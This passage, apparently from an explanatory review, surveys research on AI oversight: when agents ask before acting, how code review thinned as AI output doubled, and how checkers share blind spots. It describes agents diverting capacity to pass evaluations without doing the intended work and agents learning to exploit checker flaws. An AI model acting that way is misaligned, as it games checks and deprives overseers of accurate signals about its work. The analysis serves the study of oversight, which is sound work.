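*Φ* is the same for the agent and the human. If the agent switches from asking to acting in one situation while the human's policy stays the same, the agent's separate term doesn't change, so any gain for the agent means *Φ* rose by the same amount. The human then gains too, unless the human's separate term falls.

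The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, rules that out by requiring that the human's separate term not fall when the agent asks less. The condition could fail if the human learned something useful from being asked. For example, if a switch to asking less gained the agent 2 units but deprived the human of 3 units of learning, the human would be 1 unit worse off.

Giving the agent and the human the same reward satisfies both conditions, but it makes the theorem obvious, since whatever benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. The hard part is then writing the reward, which has to list the unsafe actions. If the designer leaves one out, the agent has no reason to ask about it.

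A weaker theorem allows the human's and the agent's rewards to each differ from a shared reward by up to *κ* per step. If the agent gains from acting, the human can then lose at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight on each step relative to the one before. When *κ* is 0.1 and *γ* is 0.99, the limit is 40, and a loss that large would be nearly as bad as the loss from an unsafe action.

Neither theorem guarantees that any oversight takes place. In the table, the human gains nothing by checking if they expect the agent to act, and the agent gains nothing by asking if it expects the human to trust it. So they can settle at −5.0 even though −0.2 is available. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, there is one that uses as little oversight as possible and that neither side can improve on alone without giving up safety, but they don't prove that the human and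 the agent will learn it.

In their experiments, learning produced a good arrangement. In a simulated grid with lava that the original agent had never encountered, unsafe moves fell from about 15 per cent to zero. In 30 tool-use scenarios kept out of training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. But a language model played the human, and checks did not become less effective as their number grew. After 65 checks, Turan's reviewer would miss four fifths of unsafe actions, which would lower the table's payoff from asking and checking from −0.2 to −4.2.

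### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized software company to show what happened to review when the volume of work doubled. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

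The company reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI tools and kept rising with further use. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the added pull requests were larger than earlier ones. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the exact effect of AI is uncertain.

Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and within months of the announcement automated reviewers covered more of them than people did. A larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Yet the *revert rate*, the share of changes that developers later reversed, stayed flat, and so did the rate of fixes after merging. Counting only merged pull requests barely changed the estimated effect of AI, so the extra work wasn't mainly code that reviewers rejected.

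The constant revert rate is some evidence against the fear that doubling output would quickly fill the product with obvious faults. The evidence is slightly stronger than it looks because the pull requests were larger, so there may have been fewer reversals per line of code.

The revert rate doesn't show that review is as good as it was. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem and traces it to that change, so the rate excludes undiscovered security flaws and working code that nobody at the company understands. Less attentive reviewers may also notice fewer faults. AI wrote a much larger share of the code towards the end of the study, with the steepest rise after November 2025, so slow-acting faults had little time to appear. The merge rate is even less informative, because a reviewer who approves everything will keep it high.

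The same figures would appear if human review had never caught many of the faults that lead to reversals, or if automated reviewers had successfully taken over the job. The company could distinguish these explanations by planting known faults in a sample of pull requests and counting how many each kind of reviewer catches. It could also ask rested experts to re-review a random sample of merged code.

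*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines human review of pull requests in software projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears when contributors are weighted differently. Among heavy users of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, or to about 40 per cent in repositories active throughout the study period. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, so AI agents don't account for all of the low rate.

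In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merges almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent wrote it. The second paper gives every project equal weight, so a few very busy projects can't dominate the result. It also found signs that projects save their attention for riskier work. Among projects that skip reviews, 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25 per cent of their bug fixes. Under Turan's model, projects should select what to review in this way, provided they judge the risks correctly.

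### The gap between doing and checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the same idea to a whole economy. Each task has a cost to automate, *c*_A, and a cost for people to verify, *c*_H. The *measurability gap* is

Δ*m* = *m*_A − *m*_H,

where *m*_A is how far machine-readable measures can capture an agent's performance and *m*_H is how far verification itself can be measured, rewarded and enforced. In practice, it represents the difference between what agents can do and what people can afford to check. The gap determines *s*_v, the share of agents' work that people can verify.

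Only verified work counts as productive. If *T*_m is the human time spent on measurable tasks and *L*_a is the amount of agent labour, the economy's capacity for measurable work is

*L*_m = *T*_m + *s*_v·*L*_a.

Suppose *T*_m is 0.5, *L*_a is 10 and half of the agents' work is verifiable. Capacity is then 5.5, and 5 units of work go unverified. If agent labour grows tenfold while the verifiable share falls to 5 per cent, capacity is still 5.5, but unverified work rises to 95 units. If the share instead falls only to 20 per cent, capacity rises to 20.5.

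Even verified agents need people to direct them. Catalini and colleagues combine measurable capacity with *L*_nm, the human capacity for steering and checking what nobody has managed to measure:

effective labour = *L*_nm^(1 − *α*) × *L*_m^*α*.

*L*_nm is the time people spend on this work multiplied by their accumulated experience. With *α* = 0.5 and *L*_nm constant, raising *L*_m from 5.5 to 20.5 increases effective labour by only 93 per cent.

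They expect the gap to widen because growing computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automation, while verification takes human time and often has to wait for results. Automating routine work may also reduce the supply of future experts, because junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing that work. Current experts record their judgement in data that firms can use to train replacements. A firm may still find it profitable to deploy unverified agents, because it keeps the gains while other people bear part of the risk.

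Catalini and colleagues propose several remedies:

- tools that make agents' actions easier to observe, and better records of real outcomes to check them against
- cryptographic records that show where data and outputs came from
- simulated practice for junior staff, to replace the experience they used to gain from routine work
- liability rules that make firms pay for harm from the systems they deploy
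- public funding for shared verification tools and data

Better tools and practice directly ease the limit on human review time, because tools shorten each check and practice lets reviewers achieve more per hour. Liability instead makes it less profitable to skip the check.

The claim that human verification will be the bottleneck is partly a matter of definition. Once people can measure a check, as with an automatic test of whether a program runs, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution, so only the work that needs people remains under steering and verification. This is a reasonable way to organise a model, but it doesn't establish how much work will need people. The formula for *L*_m doesn't establish this either, since the outcome in the example depended entirely on how fast the verifiable share fell.

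### What market prices correct

Competition might limit the damage from agents that waste a firm's computing power, because the waste reduces the firm's profits. Pinter (2026) examines this in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, using a model in which agents' actions affect both wages and the risk of an economy-wide loss.

Each firm has AI capacity *A*. Its agent puts *a* into useful work and diverts *b* = *A* − *a* to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem. The agent chooses *b* to maximise

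*m*·*Π*(*a*) + *ψ* ln(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

*Π* is the firm's profit, and *m* is the share that people expect to keep after allowing for the economy-wide loss. *ψ* is the weight the agent gives to the proxy score, and *b*₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops adding to it. If the agent diverts anything, the best choice satisfies

*m*·*Π*′(*a*) = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*).

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit of capacity, and the right side is the resulting gain in the proxy score. Diversion can be zero if even the first unit would lose more profit than it gains in score.

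If agents throughout the economy divert more, the amount of useful AI work falls and firms want fewer workers. Because the supply of labour is fixed, wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, which raises the left side of the condition, so agents divert less than they would at the old wage. The fall in wages restrains agents only because they give some weight to profit, and an agent that gave weight only to its score would divert everything at any wage.

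The probability of an economy-wide loss is 1 − *e*^(−*ξX*), where *X* is total diversion and *ξ* is the risk's sensitivity to it. The market doesn't correct this shared risk because each firm is too small to affect *X* and so ignores its own contribution. A higher risk also lowers *m*, which makes useful work less attractive to every agent and encourages further diversion.

If this feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. In Pinter's illustration, where the loss destroys 99 per cent of output, there are three equilibria. The output and risk figures below follow from the model's equations, with output equal to 1 when there is no diversion.

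| Capacity diverted | Output before any loss | Chance of the loss | Expected output after allowing for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.99 | 14% | 0.86 |
| 35% | 0.92 | 83% | 0.16 |
| 87% | 0.66 | 99% | 0.015 |

The agents have the same objective in every row, but they divert more when they expect others to divert more. The middle equilibrium is unstable, so a small change in expectations would push the economy towards the one with low diversion or the one with high diversion.

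Wages do little to prevent this. When the expected share of retained profit falls slightly, agents divert more. The fall in wages offsets only about 2 per cent of that increase at the first equilibrium and 14 per cent at the third. These figures apply to one set of illustrative parameters, so they don't measure how much discipline real markets provide.

In the one-sector model, firms install too much AI capacity when the feedback is moderate, because each firm ignores how its investment affects wages and the shared risk. With two sectors, firms can install too little in one of them. More AI in device production can make software scarce and expensive, which draws software agents back to useful work and can reduce total diversion.

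Pinter then lets owners add verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder to earn a high score without doing the job. Verification of intensity *s* multiplies the proxy weight *ψ* by *e*^(−*s*), at a cost proportional to *s*². In the example with three equilibria, *s* = 0.33 reduces the weight by 28 per cent, enough to make zero diversion the only equilibrium.

More verification doesn't always make people better off. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly offsets the improvement. Owners would buy slightly too much verification if there were no shared risk, but with that risk they may buy too much or too little. However, Pinter finds that moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification, starting from the owners' preferred choice, raises welfare if the risk feedback isn't too strong. Total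 diversion then falls without a loss of useful production, and agents do more useful work as the risk declines.

Pinter asked four language models for rough estimates of realistic values. Under their 12 central assessments, agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, with a single equilibrium in each case. Pinter notes that low diversion without shared risk was largely an input to the exercise. Some of the more pessimistic scenarios produced loss probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent.

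### Whether people have to do the checking

Pinter treats verification as something owners buy, and a machine could supply it. Turan focuses on human attention, as do Catalini and colleagues, but at the company that He and colleagues describe, automated reviewers came to cover more pull requests than people did. An automated checker doesn't get tired, and it may become cheaper and more capable along with the agents it checks. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that people will do most of the checking, at least for software.

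Even an imperfect checker can help by saving human attention for the cases that need it. In the fatigue example, a filter that cleared all 40 extra alerts would wrongly let two harmful actions through. But the reviewer would see only the original 40 alerts, and so would catch 18.8 harmful actions instead of 14.2.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the checker may have the same blind spots as the agent. The probability that a fault gets past two checkers is

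P(first misses it) × P(second misses it, given that the first did).

Suppose an agent writes 500 serious faults and a checker has caught 90 per cent of the faults in earlier tests. At that rate, the checker would miss 50. If a third of the agent's faults are of a kind that the checker never recognises, it would miss all 167 of these and a tenth of the rest, or 200 in total.

| Second checker | Faults missed by both |
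|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Another that catches 90% but has the same blind spot | 170 |
| One that catches only 70%, with unrelated errors | 60 |

The less accurate checker is much more useful here because it catches faults that the first checker missed. It could be a person, a different AI model, or ordinary software that tests the program. Its usefulness depends on how often it catches those missed faults, which its overall accuracy doesn't measure.

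Training an agent against a checker can make this worse, because the agent learns to exploit the checker's flaws, as in the verifier experiments. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some checkers out of training and using them only to audit the result.

Human reviewers aren't necessarily independent of the automated reviewer either. In the debate experiments, AI judges often did less of their own checking when another model had already criticised the answer. If people respond to an automated review in the same way, they will miss many of the same faults. The growing number of approvals without comment at the company in He and colleagues' paper is consistent with people checking less.

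The results for Turan's guard give some reason for caution about current checkers. On the 125 difficult actions, the standard version could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly every safe one. A stronger language model did only slightly better. These actions were deliberately difficult, so a checker could do much better on ordinary work.

Merge rates can't show whether people catch faults that automated reviewers miss. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that pull requests written by bots and reviewed by GitHub's Copilot merged at a rate 21.5 per cent lower than the comparison group's. The automated reviewer may have found real faults, the bots may have written worse code, or maintainers may have been less interested in their contributions. A direct test would have people and automated reviewers separately examine the same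 code, including faulty code from agents trained to satisfy one of those reviewers. If people rarely caught anything the automated reviewers missed, more human review time would do little for safety.
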